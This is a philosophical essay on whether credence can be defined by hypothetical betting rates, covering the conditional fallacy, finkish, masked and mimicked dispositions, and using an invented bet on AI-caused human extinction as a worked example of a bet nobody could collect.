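# Hypothetical-bet analyses of credence and the conditional fallacy

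## Credence, betting odds and bets nobody could collect

A person's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 (she is certain it is false) to 1 (she is certain it is true). P(A) stands for her credence in the proposition A. According to a hypothetical-bet analysis, her credence in A is a matter of the odds at which she would bet on A if she had the chance and could count on her winnings. The idea comes from two founders of the subjective theory of probability. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote about it in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published his classic statement of it in 1937.

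Critics say the hypothetical-bet analysis of credence commits the conditional fallacy, which is to analyse a state by what would happen if some condition held, while ignoring that the condition could change that state. Bets on human extinction raise a further, simpler problem, because a winner would not be alive to collect. This problem matters now because people quote probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity, and it is fair to ask what makes one such number, rather than another, the right description of someone's opinion.

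### A bet on rain

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, define the betting terms. A bet on A has a price C, which the buyer pays, and a stake S, which the buyer receives if A is true. ("Stake" here means the prize, although in a betting shop it usually means the money the customer puts down.) A bet is fair for a person if she is willing either to buy or to sell it. Her betting rate for A is the ratio q = C/S in her fair bets on A, provided that the ratio is the same in all of them.

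Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.80 that it will rain at noon tomorrow, and is offered a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. At a price of 70p she stands to gain 30p or lose 70p, so her expected gain is (0.80 × 30p) − (0.20 × 70p) = 10p, and she should buy. At 90p her expected gain is −10p, so she would do better to sell. At 80p it is zero, so she is indifferent between buying, selling and doing neither. C/S, the price divided by the payout, is then 0.80, equal to her credence.

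The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reasons in the other direction, from prices to credence. If 80p is the most she would pay for the £1 bet, and the least she would sell it for, then her credence is 0.80. The book compares this to weighing. When a lump of iron weighs two kilograms, the number means that the lump balances two copies of a standard kilogram, not that there is a "2" inside the iron. On the betting interpretation, offering someone bets is like weighing her opinion, with the £1 prize as the standard weight. Bookmakers quote the same quantity as odds. A rate of q corresponds to odds of q to 1 − q, so 0.80 is four to one on and 0.10 is nine to one against.

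Money is an imperfect unit for measuring credence, since a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and the two may bet differently even when they are equally confident of rain. De Finetti's remedy was to keep the prizes small, but Ramsey had already seen that people may not bother about trifles. The usual solution is to state prices and prizes in units of utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome. Pounds are easier to picture, though, and work just as well in examples where each pound is worth as much to the bettor as the next.

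### From bets people make to bets they would make

In de Finetti's definition, as reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person names the rate p at which she would exchange a sum S that depends on an event for the certain possession of pS. If S is one unit, her probability for the event is the certain gain she judges equal to a unit gain conditional on the event. De Finetti wrote that p is "by definition" the measure of her probability, though some readers think he was describing a way to measure it. Ramsey was more guarded, calling the method of proposing bets "fundamentally sound", but he thought it inexact, partly because offering a bet can change the opinion being measured.

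Neither man could count only bets that people really make. A woman may be fairly sure that the post has come, that her sister is annoyed with her and that the Liberals will lose the next election, and have no money on any of it. If credences were rates in actual bets, she would have no credence in these things, which is plainly false. Ramsey observed that every decision is in a sense a bet, since someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run. Counting decisions adds many more bets, but they don't measure credence precisely. The walk shows only that the traveller thought the train likely enough to run, given how much she wanted to travel and how little she minded walking. Many opinions also never guide a decision.

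The shortage is worse for compound propositions. Bookmakers sell accumulators, which are bets on conjunctions, mostly of sporting results, but hardly anyone bets on "rain tomorrow or a rail strike on Friday", let alone on that disjunction and on each half of it separately. Yet the laws of probability are largely about how credences in compounds relate to credences in their parts, and the best-known argument for those laws needs betting rates for both. In the textbook example, A and B are propositions that cannot both be true, and somebody's credences are 0.40 in A, 0.20 in B and 0.50 in "A or B". If these are her betting rates, she will buy £1 bets on A and on B for 40p and 20p, and sell a £1 bet on "A or B" for 50p. She must hand over on the third bet whatever she wins on the first two, so she ends up 10p poorer however things turn out. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book,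 and many take her exposure to it as a sign that her credences are irrational. The argument cannot be made if she has no betting rate for "A or B" until somebody actually sells her that bet.

The betting interpretation therefore turned to hypothetical bets. Rabinowicz and Eriksson distinguish an "actualist" version, on which a person's actual betting fixes her degrees of belief, from one on which her dispositions to bet fix them, and they judge the second more plausible. De Finetti had allowed for the second version. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, quotes a later passage in which de Finetti requires experiments that are "at least conceptually feasible", on an individual who may be "real or hypothetical". Extinction bets are hard to fit to this requirement, because it is not obvious what a conceptually feasible one would look like.

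Put exactly, the hypothetical-bet analysis is a biconditional:

> P(A) = q if and only if, if the person could bet on A and be paid, her betting rate for A would be q.

The left-hand side concerns her actual state of mind, while the right-hand side concerns what she would do in a situation she may never be in. One person whose credence is q but whose hypothetical betting rate is some other number would refute the biconditional. It also presupposes that there is exactly one such rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ways this can fail: a person may refuse to bet at all, want more for selling a bet than she would pay to buy it, or find a whole range of prices acceptable. The last two may just mean that her opinion is imprecise, and a defender could replace the single number with a range.

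### What "would" means

The right-hand side is a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would happen if something were so. The most popular account among philosophers comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis and uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. In the simplified form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "if A were so, C would be so" is true if and only if C holds in all of the closest worlds in which A holds. Lewis takes closeness to be similarity to the actual world. Whether a glass would break if someone dropped it therefore depends on what happens in worlds much like ours in which someone drops it. Worlds in which bubble wrap materialises around the glass as it falls are too different from ours to count.

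Adding to the "if" part of a conditional can therefore change the verdict. If I had struck this match, it would have lit; if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not. The second conditional concerns more distant worlds than the first, where different things happen. The same holds of "if she could bet on A" and "if she could bet on A with a bookmaker who knows more than she does". A defender who adds to the supposition to make a bet possible is using a different conditional, and has to show that it gives the same result as the original.

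Context also affects which worlds count as close. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. It can sound right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether speakers hold fixed his ruthlessness or his weaponry. Similarly, when we consider a hypothetical bet, we can hold fixed the person's opinion about A or let it change with her new circumstances.

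The analysis also depends on how ties between closest worlds are treated. Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world, and Lewis denied it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*. Suppose that several worlds in which a person can bet on A are equally close, and that her betting rate is 0.10 in some of them and 0.30 in others. On Lewis's view, no sentence of the form "her betting rate would be q" is then true, so the biconditional gives her no credence. On Stalnaker's view, one of these worlds is closest and her betting rate there is her credence, although it may be hard to see what makes that world the closest. If the "if" part is true in no accessible world, the usual account counts the conditional as true whatever follows "would", so a strictly impossible supposition would give the person a betting rate of 0.10 and also one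 of 0.90.

### Ada's bet

Ada, an invented person, has a credence of 0.10 in E, the proposition that AI causes human extinction by 2100. All the numbers in her example are made up. Normally we would try to work out a person's credence from her bets, but we already know Ada's, so we can check whether a given version of the analysis returns it.

If someone's credence in E is 0.10, her fair price for a bet that pays £100 if E is true should be £10. Buying at that price, she would gain £90 with probability 0.10 and lose £10 with probability 0.90, so her expected gain is (0.10 × £90) − (0.90 × £10) = £0.

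Now suppose an ordinary bookmaker offers the bet. It falls due on 1 January 2101, Ada's heirs stand in for her if need be, and interest can be ignored. If E is false, the buyer loses her £10. If E is true, she wins, but nobody is left to pay or collect the winnings, so she has lost the £10 in that case too. Ada would therefore pay nothing to buy the bet, and she would sell it at any price because she would never have to pay out. Her betting rate for E is zero whether her credence is 0.001 or 0.95. The biconditional includes the words "and be paid" because we can't use ordinary bets on extinction to distinguish an alarmed person from a complacent one.

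Bets on survival are different because someone will be alive to collect if they win. If Ada counts a pound lost as a pound lost whether or not E comes true (a large assumption when E is extinction), her fair price for a £100 bet on not-E is £90. Her betting rates for E and not-E are then 0 and 0.90, which sum to less than the 1 that the probability calculus requires. Ordinarily that would expose her to a Dutch book, in which someone could buy both bets from her for about £90 and be sure of £100. Here the buyer could not be sure of the £100, because the bet on E pays him nothing if E comes true. The missing 0.10 reflects a defect in the bet on E rather than in her credences.

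Real bookmakers have noticed the seller's side of this. In *Place Your Doomsday Bets*, Rivers (1999) reported for CBS News that the British chain William Hill was taking bets on the end of the world during the month in which Nostradamus had supposedly foretold terror from the skies. Customers could choose their own odds. Graham Sharpe of William Hill was "pretty confident that we won't have to pay out if they're correct". One Londoner, Matthew Dumbrell, bet at a million to one. Taken at face value, those odds correspond to a betting rate of about one in a million, but we can infer almost nothing about his credence from them. Customers who can name their own odds have every reason to name long ones, nobody asked Dumbrell at what price he would sell, and Sharpe said most customers were betting for a laugh and wanted to frame the slip.

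### Settling a bet and collecting on it

Ada's bet cannot be collected, because if E is true the bet has a winner but there is nobody to pay or receive the prize. Such a bet is easy to confuse with one that cannot be settled, such as a bet that the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head on the morning of his death was even. The bettor and bookmaker in that case are alive and able to pay, but nobody could ever know who won.

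De Finetti had an answer to the first sort of case. On Berkovitz's reading, he assigned probabilities only to verifiable events, so he could say that there is no probability that the number of Caesar's hairs was even, though many people would put it at about a half. This answer fits E badly. If people are alive on 1 January 2101, they will know that E was false, but if E is true, no human will be there to confirm it, though a surviving machine might be. Anyone who denied E a probability because humans could not confirm it would seem to owe an explanation of why its negation, which the people of 2101 could verify, should have one. Verifying the result is also at most half the problem, since Ada would not get her £100 even if a machine recorded it perfectly.

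Defenders of the analysis can supply the missing parties with two suppositions. The first is payment after extinction, in which the winner somehow receives her prize although humanity has gone. Dumbrell came up with this idea himself. Rivers reported that he planned to collect if the world ended because, according to Sharpe, he believed that even bookmakers would go to heaven. The second supposition is an outside bookie, a bet-taker who would survive human extinction and could settle bets on it, such as a visitor from another planet. An outside bookie could judge the result and pay, but supposing one does not guarantee a living winner, so this supposition may have to be combined with the first, or with some arrangement for Ada to enjoy the money before extinction.

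Either way, the "if" part has grown from "if Ada could bet on E" to "if Ada could bet on E and collect after everyone is dead", or "if a being who will outlive humanity were taking bets on E". The analysis returns 0.10 only if that is Ada's betting rate in the closest worlds where the longer supposition holds. Those worlds contain an afterlife in which bets are paid, or a being who expects to outlive humanity.

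## The conditional fallacy

The conditional fallacy is the mistake of explaining a statement by a conditional of the form "if this were to occur, that would occur" while overlooking that the supposed event could itself change whether the statement is true. Robert Shope named the fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978), where he argued that many of his contemporaries had committed it and that nobody had yet described it clearly. His main examples came from the theory of knowledge, in the work of Roderick Chisholm, Roderick Firth, Gilbert Harman, Keith Lehrer, Norman Malcolm and Michael Slote. He also found it in ethics, in some accounts of prima facie obligations (roughly, obligations that hold unless weightier ones override them) and in John Rawls's definition of "good".

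### Warrant and the good

Firth's topic was warrant, the support that a person's evidence gives to a statement. A statement can have warrant for someone who has never thought about it, just as she can have a credence in something she has never bet on, so it is natural to analyze warrant with a conditional. Put simply, Firth's conditional analysis is that a statement has warrant for someone if and only if, had she just decided whether to believe it, she would have been justified in believing it.

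A woman who has been dozing in a deckchair for an hour has good evidence for the statement "I have not decided anything in the last hour", so it has warrant for her, although it hasn't crossed her mind. If she had just decided whether to believe it, she would have decided something and would know that she had, so she would not have been justified in believing it. The simple account therefore gives the statement no warrant.

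The account can also attribute warrant where there is none. While she dozes, she has no warrant for believing "I have decided something in the last hour." But if she had just decided whether to believe it, she would have had excellent grounds for believing it, so the account implies that she has warrant.

Rawls's definition has a similar weakness. He held, roughly, that a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and thought them through carefully. Suppose we apply this idea to single choices, and say that something is good for a person if and only if she would want it if she had all that knowledge. A map would be good for a visitor lost in Lisbon. But if she knew all the relevant facts, she would know the way to her hotel and would not want a map, so this version wrongly implies that the map is not good for her. A defender of Rawls can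 reply that we should ask what the well-informed visitor would want for her lost self, which may save the definition but changes the conditional.

### Failure in two directions

These analyses share a form:

> X is F if and only if, were C to hold, R would follow.

In Firth's case, X is a statement, F is having warrant for a person, C is her having just decided whether to believe the statement, and R is her being justified in believing it. An analysis of this form can fail when X is F but would stop being F if C held, so that R would not follow. Chappell (2006), in *Dispositions and the Counterfactual Fallacy*, gives the example of a fragile glass that would not break if struck, because a divine protector would strengthen it for a moment.

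The analysis can also fail because C would create F. A malicious spirit might be ready to make a sturdy glass brittle as soon as anyone struck it. The glass would then break if struck, although it is not fragile. The usual example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is the electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it.

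Credence comes in degrees, so a bet causes trouble for the hypothetical-bet analysis even if it only changes how strong a credence is, without creating or destroying one.

### The bet that nobody will offer

Let A be the proposition Ada would express by saying "I will never be offered a bet on this". She knows that people rarely offer bets on such odd subjects, so suppose her credence in A is 0.95. If 0.95 were also her betting rate, £95 would be her fair price for a bet that pays £100 if A is true.

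Suppose that someone offers her this bet. The offer makes A false, and Ada can see that it does. She would be certain to lose whatever she paid, so she would pay nothing. She would also sell the bet at any price, knowing that she would never have to pay out. Her betting rate for A would be 0. The argument has four premises:

1. Ada's credence in A is 0.95.
2. If she could bet on A and be paid, someone would have offered her a bet on A.
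3. If she could bet on A and someone had offered her the bet, she would know that A was false.
4. If all of that were so, her betting rate for A would be 0.

It follows from the last three premises that, if Ada could bet on A and be paid, her betting rate would be 0. The analysis therefore gives her a credence of 0, which contradicts the first premise. (The later premises repeat what comes before them because counterfactuals do not always form chains. From "if P were so, Q would be so" and "if Q were so, R would be so", it does not follow on Lewis's or Stalnaker's account that R would be so if P were, since the closest Q-worlds may not be P-worlds.)

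A defender of the analysis can deny the first premise and say that, since credence is the hypothetical betting rate, Ada's credence in A really is 0. This position is consistent, because Ada's betting rate for not-A would be 1, the two rates sum to 1, and nobody could make a Dutch book against her. But by the same reasoning, everyone who would understand the offer and prefers more money to less is already certain that someone will one day offer them a bet on a proposition like A. Nobody believes this, and Ada would be astonished if she got such an offer.

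The defender might instead say that Ada has no credence in A, because A refers to itself, which is often a sign of trouble in logic, and so is not the kind of proposition that credences are for. However, the argument works as well with "Nobody will ever offer me a bet about my own betting". This proposition does not refer to itself, and an offer to bet on it would still make it false. Ada is also more confident of it than that a fair die will not land on six (a chance of about 0.83), and less confident of it than that a ticket drawn from a hundred will not be number 17 (0.99). It is hard to see how she could make these comparisons if she had no degree of belief in it.

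The second premise depends on what "could bet" means. Ada might be able to bet without anyone making her an offer, for instance by walking into a betting shop and asking for a price. It is debatable whether a quoted price counts as an offer, but the critic can avoid the question by changing A to "I will never have a chance to bet on this". Having a chance to bet would then make A false by definition, so disputing the second premise gains the defender very little.

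Someone who accepts that the offer would make A false could still deny that Ada would know it, because a researcher might hide the bet inside some other choice. This is the most promising premise to deny, since Ramsey thought that every decision is in a sense a bet, and ordinary decisions aren't presented as offers. But if Ada cannot see that her prize depends on A, we learn nothing about her opinion of A from her choice. If she can see it, she knows that she is in effect betting on A, and the critic can bring the problem back by rewording A again, as "I will never face a choice that I can see depends on this".

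The fourth premise assumes that Ada wants more money rather than less and acts accordingly. Some people would throw £95 away, out of politeness or because they enjoy betting, but this doesn't help a defender of the analysis, who needs Ada's betting rate to be 0.95. Neither politeness nor a love of betting would make it that number.

The defender can also accept the premises but read the analysis differently. When we imagine Ada with a chance to bet, we could hold her present opinion of A fixed, just as we can hold Caesar's ruthlessness fixed when we imagine him in Korea. The analysis would then ask what she would pay if someone offered her the bet and she remained 95 per cent confident that nobody would. In the worlds where this happens, Ada has failed to notice the offer in front of her, and it is not obvious that we should trust her prices there. The new conditional also mentions her opinion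 of A, which the analysis was supposed to explain. This is a serious objection if bets are supposed to define credence, but no objection if they are only a way to measure it.

I think the argument succeeds against the unrestricted biconditional. The defender can still limit her claim to propositions that a chance to bet would not affect, as Crispin Wright's "provisional biconditionals" do for analyses in general. But Ada still has a credence in A that is not her hypothetical betting rate. If that is possible for A, the defender has to explain why Ada's credence in rain should be a betting rate rather than something that normally matches one.

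### Why the example is not just a trick

*The Interference Problem for the Betting Interpretation* shows why the problem extends beyond contrived propositions like A. A person's willingness to bet on a proposition depends on the credence she would have if she were in a position to bet on it. On the standard model of learning, called conditionalisation, her credence after learning something equals her old credence conditional on it. Let O be the proposition that someone offers Ada a bet on A. Her betting rate then reflects P(A | O), her credence in A given O, rather than P(A).

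The two are related by the law of total probability. Ada is sure that A is false if O is true, and sure that A is true if O is false, so P(O) is 0.05 and

> P(A) = P(A | O) × P(O) + P(A | not-O) × P(not-O) = (0 × 0.05) + (1 × 0.95) = 0.95.

All of Ada's confidence in A comes from possibilities in which nobody offers her the bet, but the analysis covers only possibilities in which somebody does. Any proposition for which P(A | O) differs from P(A) causes a similar problem, though usually a smaller one. Such propositions need not be contrived. Suppose Ada's credence that nobody in her office gambles is 0.70. If a colleague offers her a bet on it, she will become much less confident, and her betting rate will be well below 0.70.

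Ramsey had this problem in mind in 1926 when he called betting an inexact measure. In a passage that *The Interference Problem for the Betting Interpretation* quotes, he wrote that proposing a bet "may inevitably alter" a person's state of opinion, and compared this with measuring electric intensity by introducing a charge. Electric intensity, now called field strength, is the force that a charge at a given point would experience, divided by the size of the charge. The obvious way to measure it is to put a charge there and see how much force acts on it. But if there is metal nearby, the new charge will move the electrons in it, and the force will then reflect their new arrangement rather than the field the experimenter wanted to measure.

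Physicists can reduce the error by using a smaller charge, since a tiny one hardly moves the electrons. De Finetti similarly advised keeping the prizes small, but this deals only with the uneven value of money. A smaller prize doesn't change the information that an offer carries, and an offer of a one-penny bet on A makes A false just as surely as an offer of a £1 million bet.

Ramsey's comparison also fits better with the view that betting measures credence than with the view that credence is nothing more than the rate at which a person would bet. It makes sense to say that a charge disturbs the field because the field has some strength before anyone introduces the charge. If bets can disturb a person's opinion in the same way, she must already have had one, which is harder to accept on the second view.

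### How far the fallacy reaches

In *The conditional fallacy*, Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006) go well beyond Shope's examples from knowledge and ethics. They begin with a passage from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, according to which a lump of sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water, and a sleeping man knows French if he would respond suitably when someone spoke French to him. They also cite Rudolf Carnap on testability, Mark Johnston on colour and Crispin Wright on truth. The fallacy is thus a possible objection to conditional analyses of physical properties, mental states and truth. Credence is a mental state that many philosophers explain in Ryle's way, so it would be surprising if their analyses were immune.

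*Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* discusses the antirealist idea that a statement is true if and only if a rational enquirer would believe it, were she suitably informed. A suitably informed rational enquirer would know that she existed, so she would not believe the statement "There are no rational enquirers". On the antirealist definition, the statement is therefore not true, and the same reasoning applies in every possible world. It seems to follow that there is necessarily a rational enquirer, which is a strange consequence for a definition of truth. The supposition introduces an enquirer whose existence makes the statement false, just as the supposed offer makes A false in Ada's case.

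We can derive a general test from the possible-worlds account of "would". Suppose that an analysis of Shope's form holds in every possible world, and consider any one of the closest worlds in which C is true. No world is closer to that world than it is to itself. Since C is already true there, "were C to hold, R would follow" is true there if and only if R is true there. According to the analysis, then, X is F in that world if and only if R is true in it. So F and R go together throughout the closest C-worlds, and we can replace R with F in the original analysis:

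> X is F if and only if, were C to hold, X would be F.

Anyone who offers the analysis as a necessary truth is committed to this. An analysis therefore avoids the conditional fallacy only if it concerns a feature that C would neither remove nor introduce. Knowledge of French meets this condition in ordinary cases, since people don't learn or forget a language because someone speaks to them. Being asleep does not, since asking someone whether she is asleep can wake her. For credence, the condition is that Ada's credence in a proposition would be the same if she could bet on it and be paid.

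Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. R must also accompany F when C holds, and this can fail even when C does not change F. Chappell imagines salt that is placed in a glass of water but passes straight through the glass by a quantum coincidence and ends up undissolved on the table, though it was soluble throughout. A betting analysis therefore requires both that the chance to bet not change the person's credence and that her betting rate match the credence she has when she bets.

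For E, Ada's proposition about extinction, these two requirements are hard to meet together. An ordinary bookmaker's offer might not change her credence, but her betting rate would not match it. If we tried to correct the rate by stipulating that a human bookmaker will be alive in 2101 to settle the bet, E would be false, and if Ada knew of the arrangement, her rate would still be zero, now for the same reason as her rate for A. Payment after extinction and an outside bookmaker are consistent with E, but either could still change her credence in it.

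## Finkish, masked and mimicked dispositions to bet

A defender of the hypothetical-bet analysis might answer that the trouble in Ada's case comes from conditionals and not from betting. The version of the betting interpretation that Rabinowicz and Eriksson find more plausible identifies credences with dispositions to bet. To get from there to a claim about what a person would do if she could bet, we need a theory of dispositions. The usual choice is the simple conditional analysis:

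> A thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C just in case it would do M if C held.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryle, Quine and Nelson Goodman as explicit supporters of the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, on which something is disposed to act a certain way in certain conditions just in case it would act that way if those conditions held. Under this analysis, the hypothetical-bet analysis of credence splits into two claims. The first is that a credence of q in A is a disposition to bet on A at rate q when one is able to bet on A and be paid. The second is that a person has this disposition just in case she would bet at that rate if she were able to bet on A and be paid. Many philosophers now think that the simple conditional analysis is false. If they are right, Ada could be disposed to bet at 0.95 on the proposition that nobody will ever offer her a bet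 on it, even though she would not bet at that rate if someone offered.

### The electro-fink, the sorcerer and the finkish bettor

C. B. Martin's electro-fink is a device that makes a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. Here "live" means "disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it". The dead wire lacks this disposition, but it would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the simple conditional analysis wrongly counts it as live.

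Martin also described the device running on a reverse cycle. The wire is live, but the device would make it dead if a conductor touched it. The wire has the disposition, but the conditional is false because the contact would remove the disposition. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, called a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. He thought Martin had decisively refuted the simple conditional analysis, and recalled that the refutation had been "a matter of folklore" long before Martin published it.

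Lewis considered an objection about timing. If the device takes any time to work, the wire is briefly both live and in contact with the conductor, so it will conduct. If the device takes no time, the example needs instantaneous causation, and perhaps we shouldn't trust our intuitions about anything so strange. Lewis replied that many dispositions take time to manifest. Suppose the wire is disposed to deliver enough current, for long enough, to electrocute somebody. An ordinary circuit breaker can then serve as the reverse-cycle device, because it cuts off the current before anyone is electrocuted. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives another everyday example, in which the fink is a bystander's readiness to douse a flammable object with water before it can catch fire.

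A credence is finkish if the offer of a bet would change it. Ada's credence of 0.95 that she will never be offered the bet is finkish, and so is her credence of 0.70 that nobody in her office gambles. The objection about timing has little force here, because Ada has to understand an offer before she can name a price, and that gives her time to revise her credence.

Credence also differs from fragility in having many possible values, so an offer that removes one disposition supplies another. The offer would remove Ada's disposition to bet at 0.95 and give her a disposition to bet at 0. She therefore resembles both the live wire and the dead wire. Hájek makes the general point in *Minkish dispositions* that a thing with a finkish disposition also lacks a contrary disposition that the same stimulus would give it.

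Some philosophers resist Martin's examples by saying that the live wire has a compound disposition. It tends to conduct but also tends to stop being live, and the two tendencies together may not amount to a disposition to conduct when touched. Lewis answered with a story about a sorcerer who takes a liking to a fragile glass. The glass is an exact intrinsic duplicate of others from the same production line, and the sorcerer has done nothing to it. But if anyone strikes it, he will at once cast a spell that toughens it and stops it from breaking. The glass would therefore not break if struck, although the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer and not the glass. Lewis assumed that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature are disposed alike. An ordinary glass from the same line is disposed to break when struck and is not disposed to lose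 its fragility, so on Lewis's assumption the same must be true of the sorcerer's glass.

This argument is of limited help with Ada, because no sorcerer changes her mind. Her credence would fall from 0.95 to 0 because of the way she reasons from evidence, which is as much a fact about her as her opinion is. An exact duplicate of Ada would react in the same way, so we can't use duplicates to show that she is disposed to bet at 0.95. Philosophers disagree about whether anything internal to a thing can interfere with its dispositions. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn reports that Sungho Choi denies this and that others accept it. Turyn accepts it too, and gives the example of drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with a person's capacities.

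The case is closer to the sorcerer's if the interference comes from outside Ada. Suppose her credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.80, and a hypnotist plans to change it if anyone offers her a bet on rain, before she can name a price. He has done nothing yet, so Ada is exactly as confident of rain as a duplicate with no hypnotist nearby, but the two would bet differently.

### The packed glass and the puritan

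Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird attacked the simple conditional analysis with a more ordinary case, a fragile glass in protective packing. If someone struck the glass, the packing would keep it from breaking, so the conditional is false, but the glass is still fragile. Johnston calls the packing a "masker". Bird calls it an "antidote", by analogy with the antidote to a poison, which saves the patient without making the poison harmless. Bird (2004) treats finks and antidotes as separate reasons why a thing can have a disposition even though the matching conditional is false. As Turyn observes, the sorcerer's glass survives because it loses its disposition to break, while the packed glass survives because the packing interrupts the process that would have broken it.

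A puritan who thinks gambling is a sin has masked credences. Suppose his credence in rain at noon is 0.80. He would neither buy nor sell a bet on rain at any price, so he has no betting rate, and according to the hypothetical-bet analysis he has no credence in rain either. But he has brought the washing in and told his wife that the picnic will probably be off. An offer to bet would not change his opinion of the weather, but it would fail to reveal it. His credence is masked even if nobody offers him a bet, just as the fragility of a glass in bubble wrap is masked even if nobody drops it.

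Masks can also be partial. Turyn's example is a lid on a cup of tea, which keeps in most of the heat but not all of it. Imagine a woman who dislikes gambling only mildly. Her credence in rain is also 0.80, but because of her distaste she will accept a £1 bet only if she expects to gain more than 10p. She will buy the bet for less than 70p, sell it for more than 90p, and refuse it at prices in between. Her opinion is precise, but a defender of the analysis who allows for imprecise credences might read this gap as a vague opinion, somewhere between 0.70 and 0.90. Her prices alone don't distinguish her from someone who is neutral about gambling and has a vague opinion about rain.

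The defender who says that the puritan's scruple masks a disposition to bet on rain at 0.80 is already talking about one part of his psychology in isolation from the rest. Turyn distinguishes a glass in bubble wrap from the larger object made up of the glass and the wrap, which is not disposed to break when dropped. The scruple is part of the puritan, as the wrap is part of the larger object. It therefore sounds odd to say that he, scruples and all, is disposed to make the bet, and more natural to say that his opinion of the weather would lead him to make it if his scruples did not stop him.

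Ada's bet on E with an ordinary bookmaker is also a case of masking, and the analysis includes the words "and be paid" to remove the mask. They don't remove it in the puritan's case, because he could collect his winnings. We could add "and has no objection to gambling", but then we would need further clauses for people who are too shy to haggle or who distrust bookmakers.

### The Styrofoam dish and the team owner

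Lewis's remaining example is a Styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam is within earshot and would tear the dish apart if he heard the sound. The dish is not fragile, and striking it would not make it fragile, but it would still break if struck. Philosophers say that the dish mimics fragility. The dead wire on the electro-fink also does what it is not disposed to do, but it becomes live first, whereas the dish remains sturdy until the Hater gets to it.

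The betting counterpart is the owner of a football team who bets on it out of loyalty. Suppose his credence in a win is 0.30. Backing his team gives him satisfaction worth 30p for every pound of the stake, and he would need the same amount to make up for the shame of betting against it. A £1 bet on his team is then worth 60p to him, 30p in expected winnings and 30p in satisfaction, so he will pay up to 60p for it. To sell the same bet, he needs 30p to cover the expected payout and 30p to make up for the shame, so he will accept no less than 60p. His betting rate is therefore 0.60, and the analysis wrongly implies that he thinks his team will probably win.

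If the bettor's loyalty were worth a flat 30p however much he staked, the defender could answer that the bettor has no betting rate, because the ratio of his fair price to the stake would vary from bet to bet. His fair price for a £100 bet, for example, would be £30.30. Larger bets would then reflect his real opinion more closely. De Finetti's advice to keep the prizes small would increase the distortion, since a fixed amount of pride or shame affects the price of a small bet proportionally more.

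Lewis responded to the Hater by requiring that a fragile thing break by a certain direct and standard process, without somebody tearing it up. A defender of the betting analysis could similarly count only bets that come about in the standard way, when the bettor weighs the prize by how likely she thinks she is to win it. This rules out the team owner's bets, but the analysis then relies on how likely the bettor thinks she is to win, which is what it was supposed to explain.

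### A monk who wants nothing

The puritan and the team owner have motives that compete with the wish for money. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who has no motives at all. He has credences, such as his confidence that the mountain he is looking at is Everest and not K2, but he has no preferences. They concluded that if such a monk is conceptually possible, any account that conceptually ties credence to preference is false.

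For the puritan no bet is acceptable, but the monk minds none of them. Offer him a £1 bet for 1p or for 99p, and he is as willing to buy as to sell. Every bet is fair for him, the ratios are all different, and so he has no betting rate. We can see the same thing in a formula that Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, uses to express the core of the betting interpretation. Let b be a bet that pays £1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and let U measure how much a person values something. Then

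> P(A) = [U(b) − U(£0)] / [U(£1) − U(£0)].

If someone's credence in A is 0.80, the value to her of a bet that pays a pound if A is true lies 80 per cent of the way from the value of nothing to the value of a pound. Her credence is therefore how much more she values the bet than nothing, divided by how much more she values the pound than nothing. The monk values all three equally, so this formula gives zero divided by zero.

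The monk's case differs from the puritan's, though a defender may want to call both masking. The puritan's scruple masks his credence, and without the scruple his ordinary liking for money would lead him to bet. Nothing prevents the monk from betting, but he has no desire for the prize, and we would have to add one to get a meaningful bet out of him. He is more like the resin from a two-part glue than like a packed glass. Resin sets when mixed with hardener, but it would be strange to say that resin on its own has a disposition to set that the missing hardener masks. Lewis pointed out that some dispositions come in pairs, so that two things produce a response together, and credence and desire seem to be such a pair. The monk's credence is disposed to produce bets jointly with a desire for the prize, but the monk himself has no disposition, masked or otherwise, to bet at any particular rate.

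Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences but no desires, and who therefore have exactly the same (empty) preferences. One might object that nobody could lack preferences entirely. Elliott thinks such people are conceivable, but that his argument doesn't depend much on them, because on the usual theories of rational choice, some sets of ordinary preferences are also compatible with more than one set of credences. To rule this out, theorists have to assume that a person has preferences over an implausibly rich range of options.

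Elliott nevertheless defends a close connection between credence and preference. He proposes asking what Zee and Zed, who want nothing, would prefer if their desires changed but their credences stayed the same. Suppose Zee's credence in rain is 0.80 and Zed's is 0.30. If both wanted money, Zee would buy a £1 bet on rain for 50p and Zed would sell it. Giving them new evidence instead would not reveal their credences, because they would still want nothing, no matter what they learned.

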